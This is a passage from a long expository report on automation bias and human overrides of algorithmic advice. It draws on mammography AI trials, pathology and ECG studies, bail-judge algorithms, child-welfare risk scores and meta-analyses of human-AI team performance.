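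A missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer in two ways. The reader may stop searching too soon, or may notice something ambiguous and dismiss it because it has no mark. The manufacturer didn't intend the second use, since the aid was meant to point out areas to examine, not to judge them. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Imagers prove too hasty dismissing breast CAD*, the software in one study marked 65% of masses on only one of the two views. A radiologist who was undecided about such a mass might choose not to investigate it because the other view had no mark.

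Eye tracking gives some idea of which is more common. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers judged mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The same people read both times, so differences between groups can't explain the drop. With the AI, their eyes paused on these images 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each pause was 0.02 seconds shorter. Their eye movements changed little while their detection rate fell by almost half, which suggests that they saw many of the missed cancers and decided they were harmless. However, these measurements are averages over the whole image, so readers may sometimes have stopped searching before they reached the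 cancer.

### Small average effects

The original trial is a better guide to the size of these effects when the aid fails less often. For *CAD in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) went back to the paper forms for the women with cancer and recorded every area the readers had marked, with and without the aid. They concentrated on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall. Readers judged a cancerous area suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often than they did unaided when the aid had correctly marked it, and 3.7 points less often when the aid had missed it. The aid had marked 48 of these areas and missed 34, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and the near-zero average had made it look as if the readers ignored the marks.

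These effects are much smaller than the 25-point fall in recall of unmarked cancers in the 2004 study, probably because the later set was full of difficult cases and the groups of readers differed. In about 13.5% of recalls of women with cancer, the reader had indicated the wrong area on the form. Most studies count such a recall as correct, although the follow-up tests might start in the wrong part of the breast.

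The aid may also have helped weaker readers while hindering the best ones. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, estimated that it raised detection by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers on the 45 easier cancers. Among the six most discriminating readers, detection fell by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers. Out of 3,000 readings, that is about 32 more cancers recognised in the first group and 13 fewer in the second. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the cutoffs for reader skill and cancer difficulty after looking at the data, so the result for six readers needs confirmation. If it is right, a programme that gave the aid to everyone would miss some of the cancers that only its best readers can find.

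### False marks

Readers seem to reject most false marks after looking at them. In the reanalysis of the trial by Alberdi and colleagues, a false mark made readers 12.3 percentage points more likely to note the area on the form, but only 4.9 points more likely to judge it suspicious. All the women had cancer somewhere else in the breast, so the figures may not apply to healthy women. In figures from Diagnostic Imaging for 234 normal cases with about two false marks each, readers would have recalled 85 of the women with the aid and 76 without it, or about one extra recall for every 50 false marks.

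*The message matters* cites several later experiments that found more harm, with wrong marks increasing false alarms and therefore recalls. The Nottingham readers, by contrast, did better with the AI even on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked. They were right 39% of the time with the AI and 21% without it.

The scores that the Nottingham readers saw beside the marks may explain this. One healthy woman's mammogram had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers found something suspicious on it when reading unaided, but only two did with the AI. They may have taken a low score as an all-clear, since it showed that the AI had assessed the same area and rated it low. That is useful when the woman is healthy, but readers could dismiss a real cancer with a low score in the same way.

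Radiologists also treat positive and negative results differently. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, they considered a system's false alarm rate when it reported cancer, but not when it reported none. This is close to correct, because the chance that a woman has cancer after a negative result depends mainly on how many cancers the system misses and hardly at all on its false alarms.

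### Deliberately wrong categories

Advice can also come as a rating of the whole mammogram. Radiologists use a standard scale called BI-RADS to record how suspicious a mammogram is. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to choose a BI-RADS category after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. The experimenters made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

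The last column of the table applies the published percentages to those 40 mammograms.

| Who decides | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Total right out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |
| The suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 28 |

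Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to choose the right category. Even so, the most experienced barely improved on the suggestions, correcting about 5.5 wrong ones and making about 5 right ones wrong. The least experienced corrected 2.4 and made 5.7 right ones wrong. If these rates stayed constant, the most experienced group would do better than the suggestions alone only if more than about 28% of the suggestions were wrong, and the least experienced only if more than half were.

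The inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. In practice, this error would lead to tests for healthy women.

The damage done by the wrong suggestions is harder to measure. Diagnostic Imaging's *New study AI bias and mammography assessment* reports that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify even without a wrong suggestion. The effect of the harmful overrides is also uncertain, because radiologists often disagree about neighbouring categories, and choosing the one next to the correct answer may not change the patient's care.

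### Tumour cells and heart traces

Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained experts made such estimates for 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task, this time with an AI estimate they could see. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but they switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates between 6% and 11%. Some of these reversals might have happened without any advice, since people don't always repeat their own judgements. In the British mammography trial, readers changed their decision about the same woman in 28% of cases between the two sessions, although the aid had no effect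 on their average accuracy.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number that one has just seen. A common measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did.

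They treat this as a bias, but it could equally be good judgement. If two independent estimates are equally accurate, their mean is, on average, closer to the truth than either, so the best weight to give the advice is 0.5. In most research on advice, people give it too little weight, about 0.3. Anchoring does harm when the advice is worse than the person's own judgement, or when people give it more weight for reasons unrelated to its quality. Time pressure was such a reason in this experiment, as the experts relied more on the AI when time was short. They did not accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, they ended up further from the truth. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

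Doctors have used computer readings of electrocardiograms, or heart traces, for much longer. The machine that records the trace commonly prints a diagnosis too. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of traces that the software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Doctors accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10% the patient was given unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

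The doctors caught about three in four of these errors, a better record than the pilots with the false fire message or the students with wrong prescribing alerts. One likely reason is that the evidence is on the same sheet as the diagnosis. But the figures cover only wrong diagnoses, so they leave out any correct ones the doctors rejected. A meta-analysis cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. It included studies of electrocardiograms and of giving drugs.

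### From the early aids to randomised trials

American regulators approved the first detection aid for mammograms in 1998, but the results in practice were disappointing. Alberdi and colleagues list some studies in which radiologists found more cancers with such aids and others in which the aids made no difference. A large American study in 2007 linked the aids to less accurate readings. The aids made two false marks on every case, which may have contributed to the poor results.

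Current AI systems are more accurate, and the Swedish MASAI trial tested one in ordinary screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the software's marks, and they decided whom to recall.

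Topol reports in *Why all mammograms should incorporate…* that with AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading, while false positives stayed at 1.4%. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which women discover between screenings. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without.

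That is roughly 82 women compared with 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Trial shows higher sensitivity with AI-supported breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that AI-supported reading also caught a larger share of the cancers. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) notes that invasive interval cancers were 16% less common. The same software is now in a Norwegian trial of 140,000 women.

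MASAI is good evidence that most mammograms don't need a second human reader. But a radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial can't show whether a human reader is needed at all, or whether recalling every woman above some AI score would have worked better or worse than letting radiologists decide.

A weaker American study compared results before and after radiologists began using an AI workflow, and gives a rough idea of what they do with the extra information. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that general radiologists recalled 10.4% of women with AI, up from 9.06%, and that the share of recalls that found cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%. That is about 13 more recalls and one more cancer found per 1,000 women. The extra recalls were therefore about twice as likely to find cancer as those made before AI, unless something else also changed between the two periods.

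### Flags that radiologists dismissed

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's opinion separate from the radiologists'. Two radiologists and an AI system each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. A mammogram that any of them flagged could go to a consensus discussion, where radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the share of flags that led to a recall and the share of recalls that revealed cancer. The last column is the product of these two shares.

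| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The radiologists dismissed more than 95% of the flags that only the AI had raised, compared with 86% of those that only one radiologist had raised, but the AI's flags led to twice as many confirmed cancers. Flags from both radiologists without the AI were almost always false, yet the radiologists recalled more than half of those women at their meeting. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that radiologists found invasive cancer in 13% of the women recalled on the AI's flag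 and 3% of those recalled on one radiologist's.

The radiologists may have been right to distrust the AI and good at picking out its few true flags. For every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, they recalled 46, found 10 cancers and dismissed the other 954 flags. If none of those 954 women had cancer, the radiologists removed many false alarms without missing a cancer. If one in 100 did, they missed about as many cancers as they found. The investigators planned to settle this by counting the cancers that appeared later among women whose flags the radiologists had dismissed.

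*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists, AI, and the two together on 758 examinations, half of them with cancer, whose outcomes were known. The counts below are derived from its published figures.

| Who decides | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the study, without AI | 61 | 126 | 187 |
| Radiologists in the study, with AI | 84 | 57 | 141 |
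| AI alone | 118 | 15 | 133 |
| Radiologists at the original screening | 138 | 17 | 155 |

The AI made the study's radiologists more accurate, mainly by reducing their false alarms, but they missed 23 more cancers with it than without it. The radiologists and the AI together made slightly more errors than the AI alone, as the uneven pairs did in Douer and Meyer's experiment with the red and green lights. But together they also caught 34 cancers that the AI alone would have missed, in exchange for 42 false alarms, a trade-off most people would accept.

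In ordinary screening, if 80 women in 10,000 have cancer, the same rates would mean about 7 more cancers caught and 1,100 more false alarms. But radiologists would probably not keep the same rates. At the original screening, radiologists raised only 17 false alarms on these examinations, compared with 126 in the study. People flag far more when half the cases they see are cancer, so test sets like this one are a poor guide to what radiologists add in practice.

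*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* avoids this problem by using 257,671 mammograms from routine screening. Two radiologists, with arbitration of their disagreements, had caught 73.9% of the cancers. The AI alone, set to raise about as many false alarms, would have caught 58.6%. The AI and one radiologist, with people still settling disagreements, would have caught 74.6%, again with about the same number of false alarms. Per 10,000 mammograms, this combination would have caught about 13 more cancers than the AI alone, but it would have required human readings and arbitration of 400 cases.

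The comparison favours the radiologists, so it is weaker evidence for keeping people involved than it looks. A cancer that a radiologist flagged led to a biopsy and entered the records, but one that only the AI would have flagged counted only if somebody found it later. The AI was also tested at a single threshold, and a lower one would have caught more cancers with more false alarms.

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the dismissals directly. They used the records of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, with long-term follow-up, and replaced the second reader with AI. Twenty-two readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases in their usual way. After arbitration, the AI arm was no worse than two human readers, within a margin of 5%, and needed less human work. The arbitrators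 removed many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found before or at the next screening.

Not all of those dismissals were mistakes, because a cancer that surfaces two or three years later may have been too small to confirm at the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that a better tool, with clearer explanations of its flags, could lead to earlier detection. That would require arbitrators to get better at telling true flags from false ones, because if they simply accepted more flags, they would also recall more healthy women.

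## Experiments and field data on decisions with and without a human override

The usual argument for letting people overrule a machine goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In 1954 he imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who hears that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. This holds even if they are no better than the formula at weighing the evidence it uses.

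In 1989 Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, replied that some cases do justify overriding a formula. But they argued that people who are free to override it think they see such cases too often, so their harmful overrides outnumber their corrective ones.

The more accurate a formula is, the stronger the evidence needed to justify overriding it. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a formula that is right 90% of the time starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, so a new fact justifies an override only if it turns up more than nine times as often when the formula is wrong as when it is right. For a formula that is right 99% of the time, the fact must turn up more than 99 times as often. A broken leg meets both thresholds, but a report that the professor looked tired at lunch probably meets neither.

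### The right to adjust a prediction

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared people who could adjust a prediction with people who had to submit it unchanged. The 292 participants, most of them students at ETH Zurich, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles, each with nine facts such as the family's social status and the student's favourite subject.

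Before each block of five profiles, participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters matched the two sources so that their predictions never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Of the participants, 108 delegated the prediction completely and 184 could change it first. Accurate predictions earned more money, but nobody learned during the experiment how accurate they had been.

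| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the other person | 66% | 73% |
| Average error of submitted predictions | 17.4 percentiles | 18.0 percentiles |
| Confidence in submitted predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |

Participants who could adjust the predictions were more willing to use the model and more confident in the results, but their predictions were slightly less accurate. They changed 63% of the predictions, so they weren't accepting them blindly. Their changes to another person's predictions were slightly larger than their changes to the model's, although the two sets of predictions were almost identical.

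Participants did not make larger corrections when predictions were further off. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of the predictions, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, by an average of 9.6 percentiles, and 64% of the others, by an average of 11.3. Sele and Chugunova conclude that participants failed to serve as an "emergency brake".

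The participants had little chance to do so, because they saw the same nine facts that the model used and knew nothing else about the students. If a student with an impressive profile did badly in the test, the profile would mislead both the model and the participant. The result is therefore good evidence about overrides by people who have no information of their own, but weaker evidence about overrides by people who do.

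The loss of accuracy was also small. Participants seem to have had some idea of which way to move a prediction, but moved it too far. If the errors follow a bell curve, random changes of the same size and frequency would have raised the average error to about 18.7 percentiles. On the same assumption, changes in the same directions but about a third as large would have made the predictions slightly more accurate than the ones participants received.

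This is a reason to limit how much people can change, and a limit may not discourage them from using a model. Sele and Chugunova took their task from a 2018 study by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can modify it, even slightly. Participants in that study chose between the model and their own unaided forecasts.

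Can higher uptake make up for the lost accuracy? It could not for Sele and Chugunova's participants, because the other person's predictions were as good as the model's. But suppose that people who turn down the model have to rely on their own judgement. The right to adjust then reduces the average error if

extra uptake × (own error − adjusted error) > original uptake × (adjusted error − model's error)

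With the figures in the table, this becomes 0.07 × (own error − 18.0) > 0.66 × 0.6. The right to adjust would be worthwhile only if people's own predictions were off by more than about 23.7 percentiles. If it instead raised uptake from 40% to 70%, own errors above 18.8 percentiles would be enough. Letting people adjust a good model can therefore be worthwhile when many of them would otherwise reject it. The argument doesn't apply where an organisation can use the model's predictions without anyone's agreement.

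### People, AI and the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and both together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation so that readers can compare experiments that used different scores.

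| Comparison | Difference | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
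| Same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person usually made the AI's results worse. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no clear difference. The test is slightly too strict because it compares the combination with whichever of the two scored higher in each experiment, and chance can inflate the higher score when they are close. This inflation is unlikely to explain a loss of half a standard deviation.

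Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both tasks below.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The hotel review results may have a simpler explanation. People who do little better than chance have hardly any knowledge to add, so most of their disagreements with the AI will be mistakes.

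The average loss may depend on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But the loss reappears in their update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the first analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

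Only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so the second figure comes from a small part of the evidence. AI agents also found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The update leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which include many of the alerts in cockpits and hospitals.

### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

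In experiments, researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can count the overrides that corrected an error and those that introduced one. Field data often don't allow this simple count, because the decision determines whether the right answer can be observed. For example, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, no one learns whether that person would have returned to court.

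Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in a large American city. Bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as missing court or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. An algorithm scores each of these two risks from 1 to 6 and recommends release or detention. The judges also see information that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges, and they often override its recommendation.

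A judge may override the algorithm only because they prefer to release more or fewer people than its designers do. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as that judge did. The corresponding comparison in alert review is between a reviewer and the alert at its best setting.

The comparison requires an estimate of what defendants would have done if the algorithm had released them but the judge detained them. The courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so judges see a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants with low scores, and 10% of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90%, with a misconduct rate of 11%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases all of them gives a rate of 12%, which is the estimate for an algorithm that releases everyone with a low score.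 Repeating this for different score limits gives the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate at each release rate.

Without the random assignment, Angelova and colleagues could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

The study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These estimates extrapolate trends beyond the judges' actual decisions, but other methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

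The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. That arrest was vivid but had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had this kind of false "broken leg" in mind, where someone mistakes an uninformative fact for a good reason to override a formula.

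A court could in principle let only its best judges override the algorithm. It would have to choose them by their results, because they were much like the other judges in age, politics and experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Managers who often overrode hiring recommendations made worse hires, and many doctors who departed from guidelines for an irregular heart rhythm chose no better than at random. But another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when a guideline doesn't fit.

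Judges also respond to considerations that have nothing to do with the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a period when judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, possibly because judges find leniency less risky when they can point to a recommendation if something goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra compliance brought little benefit.

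In Catalonia, staff who assess prisoners' risk of reoffending rarely override the algorithm they use. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18%, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. These figures are weaker evidence of undue deference than they appear, because the 18% covers only the prisoners the algorithm flags, while the agreement rate covers every assessment.

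### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child-welfare workers wrong scores, and many workers resisted them. The workers answer a hotline for reports of abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the people involved. If the model predicts a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, the screen labels investigation "mandatory", but the worker can still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

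For a time, some of the records reached the model as zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been. Their data cover 11,802 calls, and most of the scores that workers saw were correct or nearly correct.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
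| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | about 30% |

Workers were much better at noticing a score that was too low than at rejecting a mistaken label. Among families with a score of 11–15, they investigated about twice as many when the true score was higher. They still investigated 57% of families with a mistaken "mandatory" label, only nine percentage points below the rate for all families with that label. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers noticed the error when a score was too high but below the top range.

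The workers had information the model lacked, which helps explain this. They heard the call and could open the records that had reached the model as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who use the scores from the start would do as well.

The investigations mostly supported the hotline workers' decisions. Among investigated families with scores of 11–15, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. But as with bail, outcomes are known for only some cases, because nobody visited the families that the hotline workers turned away.

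The study also uses the model's corrected score as its standard. Workers could often recover a good prediction when the model received bad data, but the study doesn't test whether they improved on the model when it was working properly, which is the question in the bail study. The two results are compatible, since people who add nothing to a working system may still catch some of its failures.

### Army cadets and the public

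Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future army officers handle advice better than other people. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under in nine countries who had been to university. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

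In the easier rounds, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the trials with AI advice, and cadets did so in 3.9%. The advice was wrong in only about half of all the trials that included it. When it was wrong, the public followed it about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for other differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials, which they call *algorithm aversion*. This figure is almost certainly too high. The cadets' 516 trials seem to include every easier round with AI advice, so the advice was correct in roughly 258 of them. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so they would already have been right in perhaps 200 of those trials and had no reason to switch. Yet they count 229 trials as rejections. In most of these, the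 cadet and the AI had probably agreed from the start.

The difference in following wrong advice is more credible, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may have helped the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public got only 52% right in practice, which is close to guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

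The two groups also took part three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much because the task of identifying aircraft had not changed. Attitudes to AI may have changed, though, and the comparison can't separate any such change from the effect of being a cadet.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the experimenters described the source of the advice as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Giving more weight to a well-tested source would be useful in real life, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

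Half of the advice was wrong, so cadets with any skill at identifying aircraft were right to keep their own answers. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same reluctance to switch could have made the cadets less accurate than the system.

### Independent information, comparable skill and feedback

Overrides are more likely to help when the person has information that the system lacks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found that a second opinion based on the same evidence is less useful. It reanalysed ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time.

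As a rough estimate from their averages, the AI's advice contradicted the person's first answer in about 340 of every 1,000 cases. The AI was right in 210 of these and wrong in 130. People kept their own answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was right (about 139 harmful overrides) and 80% of those where it was wrong (about 104 corrective overrides). They made about 165 errors in the disputed cases, compared with 130 if they had always followed the AI.

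Berger and colleagues then calculated the effect of having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle each dispute. This would have raised overall accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points compared with giving the first person advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. That comes to about 130 errors, the same as always accepting the AI's answer. The second person had no first answer to defend, but often got the same cases wrong as the AI. The Allegheny workers had a better chance of catching errors because their records still contained the information the model had lost.

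A person whose skill is well below the system's has little to add without such information. In their experiment with the red and green lights, Douer and Meyer also measured how much of the final decision came from the student. Their measure uses *entropy*, written H, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome:

person's share = H(decision, once the light is known) / H(decision)

If red and green are equally common and the person follows the light 75% of the time for either colour, the person's share is 81%. The share drops to 29% for someone who follows the light 95% of the time and to 8% at 99%. A weak judge with a very good light should therefore have a share close to zero, but the weaker students with the better light had a larger share than they should have.

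A large share does not prove that a person contributed anything useful, since someone who ignores the light and tosses a coin has a share of 100%. Most of the bail judges influenced who was released, but they did so through overrides that made the decisions less accurate.

Feedback may help people learn when to override. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after their decisions. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, the combination did 0.12 standard deviations better with feedback and 0.17 worse without it, but both estimates were uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

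The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. The combination then did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it. An explanation may make wrong advice more convincing to someone who never finds out that it was wrong. But none of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Feedback also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since Douer and Meyer's weaker students had it after every trial.

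In many jobs the feedback is also one-sided. A bail judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but will never learn which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who learns only from releases that went wrong could become steadily more willing to detain people, even when the algorithm is right to recommend release.

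## Training, second reviewers and other ways to make people check

In a 2012 review of 74 studies, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt estimated that wrong computer advice makes a wrong decision about 26% more likely. If people get 20% of cases wrong on their own, they would get about 25% wrong when given wrong advice. Single experiments can differ a lot from this average. In Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, wrong alerts raised the share of students who prescribed the dangerous medicine by more than half.

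The 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues also collected proposed remedies, including training, holding people accountable and showing how confident the system is. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that the review identified a general readiness to trust as the main cause of the bias, and that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure made it worse. Most of the remedies try to change how reviewers think and do not reduce their workload.

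### A second person

In Skitka's second flight experiment, 48 pairs of students made as many errors of each kind as 48 students who flew alone. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map while working through 75 multiplication problems.

Two people checking independently would have done much better than the pairs did. Students followed 54% of the wrong instructions on average. If each member of a pair independently had a 54% chance of letting a wrong instruction through, both would let it through 29% of the time. The pairs would then have followed about 1.8 of the 6 wrong instructions, instead of more than 3.

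Skitka suspected that *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group, might cancel the benefit of a second person. She cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone at spotting brief flashes on a screen. In her own study, the co-pilots also had the multiplication to do, and they could correct a mistake only by speaking up before the pilot pressed a button. Her result is therefore weak evidence about a second reader who works alone, as in breast screening.

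NASA ran a parallel study with 48 professional pilots, and they made the same kinds of errors. Skitka notes that all of them flew in two-person crews, with no solo pilots for comparison, so the study can't show how much the second pilot contributed.

Even two independent reviewers need a rule for settling disagreements. The table uses the alert and the careful reviewer from the example with 10,000 cases. Its last column counts a false alarm as 1 and a missed danger as 10.

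| Who can dismiss an alert | Missed dangers | False alarms acted on | Total errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 24 | 50 | 74 | 290 |
| Either of two reviewers | 39 | 5 | 44 | 397 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 9 | 94 | 103 | 182 |

If either reviewer can dismiss an alert, total errors fall but more dangers get through. Requiring both to agree before dismissing an alert lets fewer dangers through but increases total errors, and it is the better rule when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Two people with the same training and the same screen will often make the same mistake, so the differences between these rules would be smaller in practice.

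### Ordering people to check, and telling them why

Skitka tested instructions and prompts in the same experiment. She told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another group that they must. She told a third group to check everything, and explained the two errors people tend to make with automated aids and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

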